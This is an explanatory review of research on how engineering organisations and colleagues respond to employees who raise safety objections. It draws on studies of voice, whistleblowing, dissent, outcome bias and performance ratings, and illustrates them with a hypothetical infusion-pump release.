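# How engineering organisations treat people who raise safety objections

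## What a safety objection is and how its reception can be studied

A safety objection is a statement by someone inside an organisation that a product, test or decision carries a risk that should delay, change or stop it. Engineers, testers and researchers raise such objections wherever people build dangerous things, and managers have to answer them, often with a deadline close and the evidence incomplete. For about fifty years, scholars have studied how organisations treat people who speak up at work. Organisational psychologists mostly study what happens to employees who offer ideas and concerns. A separate group of researchers studies people who report wrongdoing, a field that began with collections of case stories in the United States in the early 1970s. The same questions now arise at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic,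 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them). Some of their staff have the job of telling colleagues when a model is not safe enough.

### One objection, four outcomes

Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Four days before a software update goes out to hospitals, she notices that in 2 of 400 test runs the pump kept delivering after an alarm that should have stopped it. She does not know why, and the fault may lie in the pump or in the test rig. The update also corrects a battery gauge that reads too high, so hospitals want it soon. She thinks the company should delay the release by two weeks to find the cause.

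An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe may or may not say so. If she does, her manager may or may not heed her, which means holding the release or otherwise dealing with the risk, not just thanking her for her diligence. Her manager and colleagues will also form an opinion of her, perhaps as careful, difficult or both. Some months later, someone who may not have been present when she objected will decide her rating, pay and next project. These four outcomes do not always go together. For example, a manager can hold the release and resent the engineer for it, or overrule her and think more highly of her than before.

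In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Near and Miceli described a similar sequence for people who report wrongdoing. An observer decides whether something is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the person who reported it. They expected different factors to matter at each step. The observer considers how serious the matter is, where to report it and whether reporting will do any good. The organisation is more likely to stop the activity if it has an alternative and expects inaction to do it serious harm. It is more likely to punish the person if its leaders think the charge is frivolous, or if they can easily do without that person. By that reasoning, our engineer is less likely to be punished if she is the only one who understands the alarm code, whether or not she is right. The sequence has no separate step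 for what people come to think of the speaker, although that opinion presumably shapes much of what follows.

Researchers have often blurred these outcomes in their measurements. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 163 articles on what follows when employees speak up, and found that a popular measure, the manager's "endorsement", mixes several things. In one widely used questionnaire, managers say whether they agree with the employee's comments, find them valuable and would pass them upwards. Another adds whether they would recommend the employee for promotion. A manager who would hold the pump release at once but never promote the engineer would get a middling score, which hides the difference between how the manager treats the objection and how the manager treats the engineer. Nieberle and Fladerer propose a shorter scale that covers only what the manager will do to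 carry out the suggestion.

An older review, *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015), found a related problem in research on fairness at work. Researchers have usually measured whether employees had an opportunity to speak, and only rarely whether they spoke or whether anything changed as a result. In one of the few studies of actual speaking that the review cites, from 1996, people whose input was not acted on produced 41% less than people whose input was. So a finding that "speaking up" is good for employees may be a finding about having the chance to speak, and our engineer can learn little from it about what happens after a refusal.

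### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

The academic use of "voice" goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or speak up and try to improve things, which he called voice. Loyalty, often listed as a third response, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving and may lead them to speak. Hirschman noticed that easy exit weakens voice. When a school declines, for example, the parents who care most about quality may be the first to take their children out, and the school loses the people best able to say what is wrong. When an engineer resigns over the pump, her employer may likewise lose the person best able to explain the objection.

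The scheme fits employment imperfectly because the person who hears a complaint has power over the person who makes it, and may take it for disloyalty. A loyal employee may therefore say nothing. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018) point out in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* that silence can belong under exit, when people leave because nobody will listen to them, or under loyalty, when they stay and hope that things improve.

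Hirschman's concept of voice covered everything from grumbling to violent protest. Organisational psychologists have narrowed it to speaking up at work, by choice, with ideas or concerns meant to improve how things are done. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating such input to someone higher up, and silence as withholding it. By this definition, a colleague who never saw a failed test run is not silent about it, so a quiet meeting is poor evidence either that the work is safe or that people are afraid to object.

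Voice can be promotive, proposing an improvement such as a better way to test alarms, or prohibitive, pointing out a problem or harm. Most safety objections are prohibitive. Nieberle and Fladerer trace the distinction to a 2012 paper by Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh, who expected prohibitive voice to be riskier for the speaker because listeners may become defensive and miss the good intention. Their questionnaire builds in that expectation. One item for promotive voice is about raising suggestions to improve the unit's procedures, while some of the items for prohibitive voice are about daring to speak even if it would embarrass others or hamper relationships with colleagues. A high score on these items therefore already includes a willingness to risk social friction, so comparing the two scores partly measures how much friction people will put up with.

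Psychological safety is a property of the group around the speaker. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as a shared belief among a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. In practice, this means members believe they can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without being punished or humiliated. A close-knit team may still lack psychological safety, because its members may suppress disagreement to protect their closeness. Since the belief is specific to a team, an engineer may feel safe among her fellow developers but not in front of the committee that approves releases.

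Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, to someone able to act on it. Near and Miceli's definition, which most later researchers adopted, covers reports of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. It excludes people who merely dislike a legitimate decision. Some scholars reserve the word for reports to outsiders, but Near and Miceli included internal reports because nobody had yet shown that they involve a different process. By their definition, our engineer is not yet a whistleblower, because she and her manager only disagree about a risk. She would become one if the company hid the failed runs from a regulator and she reported that. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* uses "whistleblowing", "speaking up" and "voice" interchangeably, so a reader who applies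 a figure from one literature to another has to check which act the researchers counted.

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern, from exclusion and poor ratings to dismissal. It can be hard to establish that the concern caused the harm. If an engineer who raised a concern later gets a poor rating, her manager can point to a missed deadline, and she may really have missed it. Near and Miceli add that someone who suffers retaliation may report it as a new wrong, which starts the process of reporting and response again.

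### People whose job is to object

Unlike the pump engineer, who writes software and objected once, the staff of a safety function are assigned to find risks and object to them. They include testers, security reviewers and AI safety teams. In early work, Near and Miceli wrote that internal auditors and ombudsmen may have an official duty to report certain wrongs and still come under unofficial pressure to keep quiet. Their example was an auditor at the US Defense Department who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and then, by his own account, was transferred against his will.

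The voice literature says much less about such staff, and the reason lies in its definitions. Nieberle and Fladerer, like Morrison, treat voice as discretionary, something an employee could have left undone. A tester who reports a failed test is doing the job. It would be rash to assume that the findings carry over. Listeners may forgive an objection more easily when the speaker had to make it, or they may discount it for the same reason, as the sort of thing testers always say. (Software teams have a word for a person who holds up a release, "blocker", and it is no compliment.)

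Safety reviewers also differ from other employees in how often they speak up. Experiments have mostly looked at a single instance of speaking up, and field studies have mostly taken one measurement at one time, so Nieberle and Fladerer list the employee's history of speaking up among the gaps in the research. They ask whether people who speak up often are received less well, and cite early evidence that employees who strategically hold back make their remaining contributions look better. An ordinary engineer can let minor concerns go to save her credibility for a serious one, but a safety reviewer who did so would be neglecting her job.

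Some safety functions also have stop authority, the formal power to halt work or a release without first persuading the person in charge. An objection backed by this power takes effect whether or not anyone likes it, but the power does not determine what people think of the objector or how they act on that opinion later.

### Right or wrong, heeded or ignored

So far nothing has depended on whether the engineer is right. Crossing that with the manager's decision gives four cases.

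| | Manager heeds the objection | Manager ignores the objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Objection right** (the pump has the fault) | The company finds and repairs the fault. No patient comes to harm from it, and the visible result is a two-week delay. | The pump ships with the fault. It may injure someone, or by luck it may not. |
| **Objection wrong** (the test rig has the fault) | The company loses two weeks, and hospitals go on using pumps with a misleading battery gauge. | The update ships and works. People may remember a false alarm. |

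The public mainly hears about the case at the top right, and only if someone is hurt. Investigators, lawyers and reporters then search the company's files for anyone who knew, and they find the engineer's email. In the other cases no event prompts a search, and a prevented accident looks much like a needless delay.

Even among correct objections, only a small share become publicly known. Suppose a hundred companies each ship a real fault over an engineer's objection, and each fault has a one-in-twenty chance of injuring a patient before a later update happens to remove it. All hundred engineers were equally right, but only about five companies will have an injury. Readers of the five inquiry reports will naturally conclude from what they see that engineers are right and are ignored, while managers at the other ninety-five companies will just as naturally conclude that their engineer worried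 too much.

Researchers who collect cases also filter them. *Those who listen* describes how three people's stories came to count as whistleblowing cases. The criteria included media interest, confirmation by legal authorities and how readily the narrators called themselves whistleblowers, but the decisive one was the researcher's own opinion that the story served the general interest. In an interview in India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (2005), another researcher recalls finding subjects through a support line for whistleblowers that had taken nearly 1,000 calls. People whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem seldom call such a line. Collections like these can show that retaliation happens and how it unfolds, but not how often. They also leave out people who were too frightened to speak, so they are biased in more than one direction.

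Objections in the bottom row deserve more attention than they get. Near and Miceli allow that a charge may be frivolous or invalid, and that the two sides may disagree because one has information the other lacks. The pump manager may know that the same rig produced the same false failure last year. A mistaken hold wastes money and time, and here it is also dangerous, since a nurse may trust the wrong battery reading. Near and Miceli say any organisation faces a dilemma, because it needs the information that people who report problems supply, but could become unable to function if managers' right to decide were routinely challenged. The engineer's request was still reasonable, because two unexplained failures in 400 runs are a reason to look even if the rig turns out to be at fault, and a fair judgement of her would rest on what she knew that week.

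### What each kind of study can show

In an experiment, researchers can vary one detail of a situation to find out what changes people's judgment of a speaker, but the speaker is often fictional, so there are no career effects to measure. Workplace records of ratings, pay and promotion show how real employees' careers went, but seldom whether their objections were right. Surveys can include people who kept silent, so researchers can use them to estimate how common silence and retaliation are, to the extent that respondents report them accurately. Accident investigations can reconstruct who warned whom and what the answer was, but the cases are chosen because they ended badly. Interviews show how objectors and managers understood what they were doing, but not how typical those people are.

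Surveys need to be large to include enough people who have raised a safety objection. *The right to speak up and the channels for doing so* (2024), from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, estimates that of 1,000 employees in Norway, about 160 will have come across wrongdoing in the past year and about 80 will have reported it. Few of those 80 will be engineers with a safety concern.

Experiments and surveys can also disagree, as they do on the fear of retaliation. A 2005 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, found that the threat of retaliation lowered people's stated intention to report wrongdoing but was unrelated to whether they had actually reported it. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, caution against concluding from this that real whistleblowers are undeterred, because the surveys measured fear after the event. In one 1984 study,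 employees who had taken a complaint outside the organisation expected retaliation most, more than those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. They may have been afraid beforehand and reported anyway, or become afraid because of what happened afterwards, and a single questionnaire cannot distinguish the two. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured the supposed causes first and the reporting later. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared hypothetical with real decisions and found that much the same factors matter in both, but that employees imagining a case underestimate how strongly retaliation affects the real choice. If that holds for engineers, experiments with imagined cases will tend to find the right direction for the effect but underestimate its size.

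## Experiments on how people judge dissenters and bearers of bad news

An engineer who asks to hold the pump release disagrees with her colleagues and brings them bad news. She may also refuse to sign the release form that they have already signed. Psychologists have studied these acts separately, mostly in laboratories, where they can keep the wording of an argument the same and change only who makes it or what happens afterwards.

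### The member who will not come round

In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter published an experiment in which he invited University of Michigan students to join clubs. He made some clubs more cohesive by filling them with students interested in the club's subject, and filled the rest with students who were not. At its first meeting each club read the case of Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent, and had 45 minutes to discuss how the authorities should treat him. The options were on a seven-point scale from love and affection to extreme punishment.

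Three people in each club were working for Schachter. The "mode" adopted whatever view most members held. The "slider" began by disagreeing and let the others persuade him. The "deviate" argued for the option the members most opposed, usually punishment, and never changed his position. Afterwards the members nominated one another for committees and said how much they wanted each person to stay in the club. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* reports that they wanted the deviate least. They nominated him for the lowly correspondence committee more often than expected by chance, and for the executive committee less often. The slider did about as well as the mode, so the members seem to have minded disagreement much less once it was over.

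In most clubs, members also talked to the deviate more and more as the meeting went on. Only in the cohesive clubs that found the case relevant did they start to talk to him less towards the end. Later researchers found that members first try to persuade the dissenter, then ask him to go along so that they can finish, and finally talk among themselves as if he were not there. When an engineer objects four days before a release, colleagues probably skip much of the persuasion and soon ask the engineer to go along.

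Richard Emerson repeated Schachter's experiment with high-school boys and published the results in the American Sociological Review (1954). The boys ranked the deviate lower in cohesive groups than in loose ones, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. In Schachter's original it had reached only the 12% level, so the first evidence for the well-known claim that close-knit groups are harder on dissenters was weak. Overall, the boys rejected the deviate less than Schachter's students had. When they filled the committees, they favoured the mode more than they punished the deviate. Their own opinions also moved further in his direction, by about 0.7 of a point on the seven-point scale in the cohesive groups. Emerson also noticed that in most of these discussion clubs one or two members ranked even lower than the deviate, and that these were always the ones who had said least.

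Sixty years later, Wesselmann and colleagues (2014) repeated Schachter's experiment. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Participants again voted against the deviate, but the effect was smaller, and the committee result did not replicate. Groups probably turn against a persistent dissenter, but less strongly than Schachter reported.

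Schachter's explanation was that people rely on one another for opinions that no fact can settle. If everyone in the club thinks Johnny Rocco needs help, each member can feel sure of it, but a single dissenter makes them less sure. Emerson added that this applies only when the members want a valid answer and the evidence leaves the matter open. By this reasoning, an engineer who can make the pump fail on demand should meet less resentment than one with two unexplained failures in 400 runs. Neither man varied the strength of the evidence, so this is only a prediction. If it is right, engineers who object before the evidence is conclusive will meet more resentment, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean waiting for an injury.

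Tata, Anthony and colleagues, in *Proportionate group size and rejection of the deviate*, pooled 23 studies and found that groups reject dissenters more strongly when dissenters make up a smaller share of the group. An engineer who raises an objection should therefore face less rejection with an ally. In a release meeting of eight, a second engineer with the same worry raises the dissenting share from an eighth to a quarter.

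### Bad news from someone who did not cause it

Unlike Schachter's deviate, who appeared to have chosen his position, the messengers in *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) had no control over the news they delivered. The researchers registered the plan for the first of their eleven experiments in advance. In it, a messenger told participants the result of a random draw. Participants who got bad news found the messenger less likeable than those who got good news, although the messenger had no influence on the draw. Psychologists already knew that people think badly of those who criticise them. As The Psychologist points out, that reaction can be justified because a reviewer may be biased, but it is hard to suspect bias in someone reporting a random draw.

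In the later experiments, participants disliked the person who gave them the news but not a bystander. They disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected, and the more they disliked him, the more they tended to think he wished them ill. John and colleagues attribute this to people's desire to make sense of chance events. Someone who has just lost a draw wants a reason for it and finds one in the messenger. In the last two experiments, participants disliked the messenger less when John and colleagues made it clear that he meant well. According to Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, which describes the same research, an apology or an expression of sympathy was not enough.

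This suggests that our engineer would do better to open with "I want hospitals to be able to trust this update" than with "I'm sorry to do this to you", and that she should mention the first odd test result when she sees it, so that the second is less of a surprise. But unlike the innocent messengers in these experiments, she went looking for faults, found one and is now asking for two weeks of other people's time, so her manager has real grounds for connecting her with the loss. The experiments isolate a dislike that would exist without those grounds, but they do not measure how much it adds when the grounds are there.

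### Refusing what others have accepted

A refusal on principle goes further than disagreement, because it implies that the people who went along did something wrong. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, ran four experiments on how people react to such refusals. In three of them, participants played detective and read about three burglary suspects, two white men and one black man. The black man's criminal record and lack of an alibi made him the obvious choice, and most participants picked him. They then saw a form supposedly from another participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose and called the task offensive. In two of these experiments, observers judged the same forms without having chosen a suspect themselves.

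Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the work, collects the figures. In the table, d is the gap between the average ratings of the two people, measured in standard deviations, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.

| Experiment | Judges who had gone along themselves | Uninvolved observers |
|---|---|---|
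| Study 1: speech against one's own opinion, 60 people | Preferred the person who complied (d = 1.19, p = 0.02) | Preferred the refuser (d = 0.72, p = 0.03) |
| Study 2: detective task, 49 people | Leaned towards the person who complied (d = 0.71, p = 0.10) | Leaned towards the refuser (d = 0.53, p = 0.21) |
| Study 3: detective task, 117 men | Preferred the person who complied (d = 0.61, p = 0.02) | No clear difference (d = 0.27, p = 0.33) |
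| Study 4: detective task, 79 people | Preferred the person who complied (d = 0.96, p = 0.001) | Not included |

In the third study, participants who had picked the black suspect expected the refuser to look down on them, and this expectation accounted for their dislike. In the fourth, participants who first spent eight minutes writing about a quality they valued in themselves did not reject the refuser, presumably because they felt less need to defend themselves.

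The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In 2015 a large project to repeat published psychology experiments included the fourth study. According to Reinhart (2017), in *Resenting moral rebels*, 75 people did the task online. Twenty judged someone who had complied, 28 judged a refuser, and 27 judged a refuser after the writing exercise. The overall test was not significant (p = 0.147), and the project recorded the replication as a failure. Monin replied that the replicators had not consulted him and had turned the eight-minute essay into a short online question. The simpler comparison, between the refuser and the person who complied, showed a difference in the same direction as the original study, of about half a standard deviation (p = 0.097). FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists a second failed attempt, from a collection of student replication projects. Replication Index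 also notes that the original p-values cluster just under the usual threshold, more closely than would normally happen by chance.

Still, every comparison in the middle column of the table has the same sign, as does the one from 2015. It is reasonable to believe that people who went along resent those who refused, but not that the effect is as large as 0.96. The evidence for the writing exercise comes from a single small study.

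*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) looked at a related case from everyday life, what meat eaters think of vegetarians. Of the meat eaters, 47% came up with negative words, and the words were more negative among those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of them.

In the pump example, the colleagues who saw the same test log and signed may judge the engineer most harshly, while a reviewer from another department who signed nothing may well admire her. That would be a reason for her to object before her colleagues sign, if she can.

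Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) studied moral objection in organisations, which they distinguish from whistleblowing by its audience. A whistleblower usually reports something clearly wrong to people who did not know about it, while a moral objector complains about something less blatant to people who are often taking part in it. In three experiments, observers saw objectors as less warm than people who complied, but the penalty was smaller when the objector had formal power, because observers expected someone in that position to object. If expectation softens the judgement, a reviewer whose job is known to include objecting should be judged less harshly than a programmer who objects outside her role. However, the experiments varied power, not job description, and many safety reviewers have a duty to object without having formal power.

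### Luck and the manager who overruled her

People also judge the manager partly by results he did not control. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of other people's decisions under uncertainty and their outcomes. In one, a physician performs a heart operation on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. Some students read that the man lived and others that he died. The odds were the same in both versions, and the students knew everything relevant that the physician had known. Yet across five studies, students rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the outcome was good. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings.

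This is outcome bias, and it works against safety objections because most risky decisions end well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied decisions that end well only by chance. Their participants, who included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near-miss in which only luck prevented failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure, even though the decisions that led to the near-miss were no better than those that led to the failure.

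In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data and added a paragraph about earlier near-misses for some of them. Those who read the extra paragraph felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, though they do not seem to have revised their estimate of the odds. NASA managers similarly came to feel less at risk from damage on shuttle flights before the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

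Some updating would be fair, but in this case only a little. Suppose the pump manager thinks it equally likely that the fault lies in the pump or in the test rig, and that a real pump fault has a one-in-twenty chance of injuring a patient before a later update removes it. He ships the pump, and nobody is hurt before the update. The chance of that outcome was 95% if the pump was faulty and 100% if the rig was, so the probability that the pump had the fault falls from 50% to 0.475/0.975, or about 49%. The engineer's objection is almost as strong as when she made it. If people at the company behave like the participants in these experiments, they will think that the manager was right and that the engineer raised a false alarm.

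Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen take more risk afterwards, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience with such hazards. So it matters whether the pump company's test report describes the same log as "398 of 400 runs passed" or "the pump twice went on delivering after an alarm".

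### Speaking up in front of others

The engineer can also choose where to object. *Keeping It Between Us* (Isaakyan, Sherf, Tangirala and colleagues, 2021) found that managers back an employee's concern less when it is raised in public than in private. Public concerns threaten the manager's image and make the manager defensive. The difference is larger for employees outside the manager's inner circle. A trusted deputy can question the release in a full meeting with little risk, but a new hire who asks the same question may seem to be trying to show the manager up.

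That seems to favour objecting privately, which will often be the right choice. But nobody else hears a private objection, and a manager who is already inclined to ship can let it drop. It also does nothing for colleagues who think they are alone in their doubts. In an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from unanimity, and that one challenger frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. The engineer might therefore go to her manager first and to the meeting if his answer does not satisfy her, although with four days left she may only have time for one.

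### Students, strangers and single meetings

Most participants in these experiments were students or people doing a task online, and they judged a stranger once. Schachter's club members did not depend on the deviate's future work, as engineers may depend on a colleague who raises a safety objection. The deviate also had no data or expertise to support his view that Johnny Rocco should be punished.

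A working history could change the results in either direction. Colleagues may listen to an engineer with ten years of good judgement more readily than to a stranger, but they may stop listening after five false alarms. As noted earlier, Nieberle and Fladerer list the speaker's record among the gaps in this research, and it may well be the most important gap for safety staff, who raise objections routinely. Liking someone is also different from deciding her pay. Ethan Burris's experiments on employees who challenge a plan come closer to that decision because they include performance ratings.

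Some laboratory findings also hold among professionals. The NASA staff misjudged near-misses as the students did, although they had more reason than most people to know better. In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues report six experiments that found practically no difference (d = −0.01) between how harshly people judged a deviant member of their own group and an equally deviant outsider, although a prominent theory of group behaviour predicts harsher judgement of the member. So an engineer's own team does not seem to judge her objections more harshly just because she is a member. If Monin and colleagues are right, it matters more whether the team has already signed off.

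### Unpopular and useful

Groups can benefit from a dissenter they would rather not have. *Conformity and Deviance* describes a study in which Wall, Galanes and Love (1987) asked 24 student groups of four to seven people to choose and rank five workshop topics for new students. The researchers counted every disagreement that involved at least three people and lasted more than two statements, and rated each as constructive or destructive. Groups with mostly constructive conflict did the best work but were the least satisfied, while groups with no conflict did the worst work and enjoyed themselves the most. The researchers did not assign any groups to argue, so the better work may have come from abler or more committed students who also argued more. The result is still a reason not to judge a release meeting by how pleasant it was.

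Nemeth has tested how dissent affects a group, and whether appointing someone to disagree has the same effect. She describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two others agreed. A third person either agreed too or argued for high compensation, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate whom the experimenter had asked to take the opposing side. A program supplied all the arguments, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical ones. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held.

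That experiment left open what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose own view was unknown. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even the advocate known to believe the position had less effect, apparently because the others knew the role was assigned. Nemeth's explanation in the interview is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

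Simply allowing people to argue may also help. In another experiment, in the United States and France, Nemeth and colleagues compared the standard brainstorming rule, which forbids criticism, with an instruction to debate and even criticise. Groups told to debate generally did better, but the experiment again measured ideas rather than decisions, and a group that thinks of more options can still pick a bad one.

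In The Waiter's Pad's *Charlan Nemeth* (2018), Nemeth warns that people who take the risk of dissenting should not expect anyone to think better of them for it. She adds that a dissenter has to be consistent over time to have any impact, as Schachter's deviate was and his slider was not. An engineer who soon drops her objection will probably keep her colleagues' goodwill, but she will do less to change their minds.

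Safety staff fall somewhere between Nemeth's two kinds of dissenter. The company assigns them to object, as an experimenter assigns a devil's advocate, but a tester who reports that the pump kept running after an alarm believes her report.

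## Workplace studies of ratings, pay and promotion

The manager who hears a safety objection often also rates the objector's performance, which affects her pay and her next job. The students in Schachter's experiment had less power over the deviate they disliked, and could do little worse than put him on the correspondence committee. Researchers have compared how much thousands of employees speak up with how their managers rate them and, more rarely, with their pay, promotions and departures. People who suggest improvements usually do well, while those who point out problems do less well, and some studies suggest they are worse off for speaking up. The main studies of ratings were done in restaurants, not engineering firms.

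### Challenging the boss

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, distinguished two ways employees speak up to managers. Employees use challenging voice to try to change accepted practices, policies or plans, and they address it to the people who devised or must uphold them. They use supportive voice to try to preserve existing practices, policies or plans, for instance by defending a policy that others want to drop.

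In the first of his three studies, 281 restaurant managers described how they spoke to their district manager, and their supervisors rated their performance. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the studies, speaking supportively was associated with better ratings and challenging with poor ones.

The questionnaire makes this harder to interpret. Nieberle and Fladerer reprint its items, and one for challenging voice is "I challenge my District Manager to deal with problems around here". The three items for supportive voice have little to do with defending existing policy. One is "I keep well informed about issues where my opinion might be useful", and the other two are about getting involved and encouraging others to get involved. A conscientious manager who never defended a policy could score high on all three. So the study may partly have compared people who confront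 their boss with people who take an interest in their work.

The two experiments compared the kinds of voice more directly. In one, 45 people (MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals) played a manager and read an employee's comments, which were either challenging or supportive. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt that employee's ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates, each with a role such as chief of operations, planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. Members who challenged again tended to get lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions.

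Burris found that perceived loyalty and perceived threat both helped explain these results, in different ways. The pump engineer might ease doubts about her loyalty by explaining that she wants the update to succeed. That explanation will do less to reassure a manager who chose the release date, promised it to the hospitals and now feels that his own competence is in question. *When Are They More Likely to Listen?* (Li, 2017), a dissertation on how managers respond to voice, describes research from 2014 in which managers who doubted their own ability were the most likely to become defensive and reject employees' ideas.

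Some of the threat may come from how researchers set up such experiments. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that in a typical scenario, including Burris's, the manager proposes a plan, and the employee then criticises it and offers another. The employee is therefore contradicting the manager as well as raising a problem. "We need to find out why the pump kept running" may lead to the same two-week delay as "I disagree with your release date", but only the second statement directly contradicts the manager.

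Burris's definitions also suggest a way to object. If the pump company has a rule that someone must explain every alarm failure before a release, the engineer can ask her manager to follow it. That counts as supportive voice because she is defending an accepted policy, while the manager who wants to ship is proposing a change. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers hear it that way. The experiment would be cheap and useful for safety staff, who often have a written procedure to point to.

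UT Austin's *Companies That Quiet Employee Opinions Alienate Workers* (2009), which described an early version of Burris's paper before he published it, said that employees who keep quiet for fear of repercussions are not just paranoid. That is fair for employees who challenge a manager's plan, but other studies, including one by Burris, found more favourable results for speaking up in general.

### Suggestions and warnings

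*Are You Speaking Up and Being Heard?*, FIU's summary of that later study, reports that managers generally see employees who speak up as better employees. Most of the research that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed supports this. Exceptions include a 1998 study by Van Dyne and LePine, which, according to Li, found no general relationship between speaking up and supervisors' ratings.

The results make more sense when researchers separate promotive voice, which suggests improvements, from prohibitive voice, which points out problems. Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*. Voice overall had a moderate positive association with job performance, but this was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped beyond them. So employees who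 speak up may get good ratings mostly because they are good employees. When the two forms were considered separately, promotive voice was associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse.

Nieberle and Fladerer add that most researchers have measured voice with questions about suggestions, even when they were writing about voice in general. The claim that speaking up helps your rating is therefore mostly about suggestions, and the less favourable result for prohibitive voice is more relevant to an engineer with a safety objection. Even that result may partly reflect manners, because the usual questions on prohibitive voice have a lot to do with embarrassing colleagues.

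In the studies that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, managers were more willing to back suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) than warnings about problems (prohibitive voice). They were also more willing to back ideas that were important but took little effort to carry out. Finding the cause of two alarm failures is important but takes two weeks, so managers may be less willing to back it.

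Colleagues also seem to give more credit for suggestions than for warnings. *The social consequences of voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-wave field study and an experiment on how peers respond to people who speak up. According to Psych Safety's *The Social Consequences of Voice*, the researchers surveyed cadets for the field study from the 36 teams that represented West Point, the US Army's academy, in the Sandhurst military skills contest. Cadets who suggested improvements gained status among their teammates, and those with more status were more likely to emerge as leaders. Cadets who raised concerns about harmful practices got no such benefit. The benefit of making suggestions went mainly to men, so a woman who makes suggestions instead of giving warnings, to avoid being penalised, may gain less than a man would.

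Nieberle and Fladerer reported in 2022 that managers thought women more competent when their way of speaking up departed positively from the gender stereotype, for instance by being assertive and focused on the task. The earlier result on gender concerned peers rather than managers, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to give women simple advice.

Colleagues can help when warnings go unrewarded. In a 2021 study that Nieberle and Fladerer describe, people who publicly backed a colleague's contribution raised that colleague's status. This held for men and women, and for both suggestions and concerns. The supporters also gained more status themselves than if they had kept quiet, promoted themselves or added another idea. If another developer tells the release meeting that the engineer is right about the alarm, both may gain status.

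### What the manager noticed

An employee may think she has raised a problem several times while her manager remembers a couple of casual remarks. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, studied this kind of disagreement among 7,578 employees and 335 general managers of an American restaurant chain. They compared employees' and managers' views of how much the employees spoke up, then looked at performance ratings and at who left involuntarily.

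Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. Employees whose own estimate of how much they spoke up was higher than their manager's had worse outcomes, and those whose estimate was lower had better ones. So two people who believe they speak up equally often can get quite different ratings, depending on what their managers have noticed.

One reading is that managers reward speaking up only when they notice it. An engineer who mentions a concern about an alarm in a long message thread, in the corridor and in the comments of a test report may feel that she has objected three times, while her manager may think that she never objected. A short written objection with a clear request would make this misunderstanding less likely.

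Nieberle and Fladerer explain that anyone rating how often a person speaks up has to remember what that person said and judge whether it was constructive, and that both are easier if the rater already thinks well of the person. A manager who likes an employee may therefore remember more of her suggestions and also rate her higher. Some employees who overestimate their contribution may also overestimate the rest of their work, in which case they could deserve a lower rating.

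Huang and colleagues (2018), in a study included in Nieberle and Fladerer's review, also found that managers' opinion of what an employee said depended on how good their relationship with the employee was. Li cites a 2015 study in which speaking up helped ratings more for full-time employees and for people whose colleagues often asked them for advice. A contractor who tests pumps three days a week may therefore get less credit than a full-time senior developer for the same warning.

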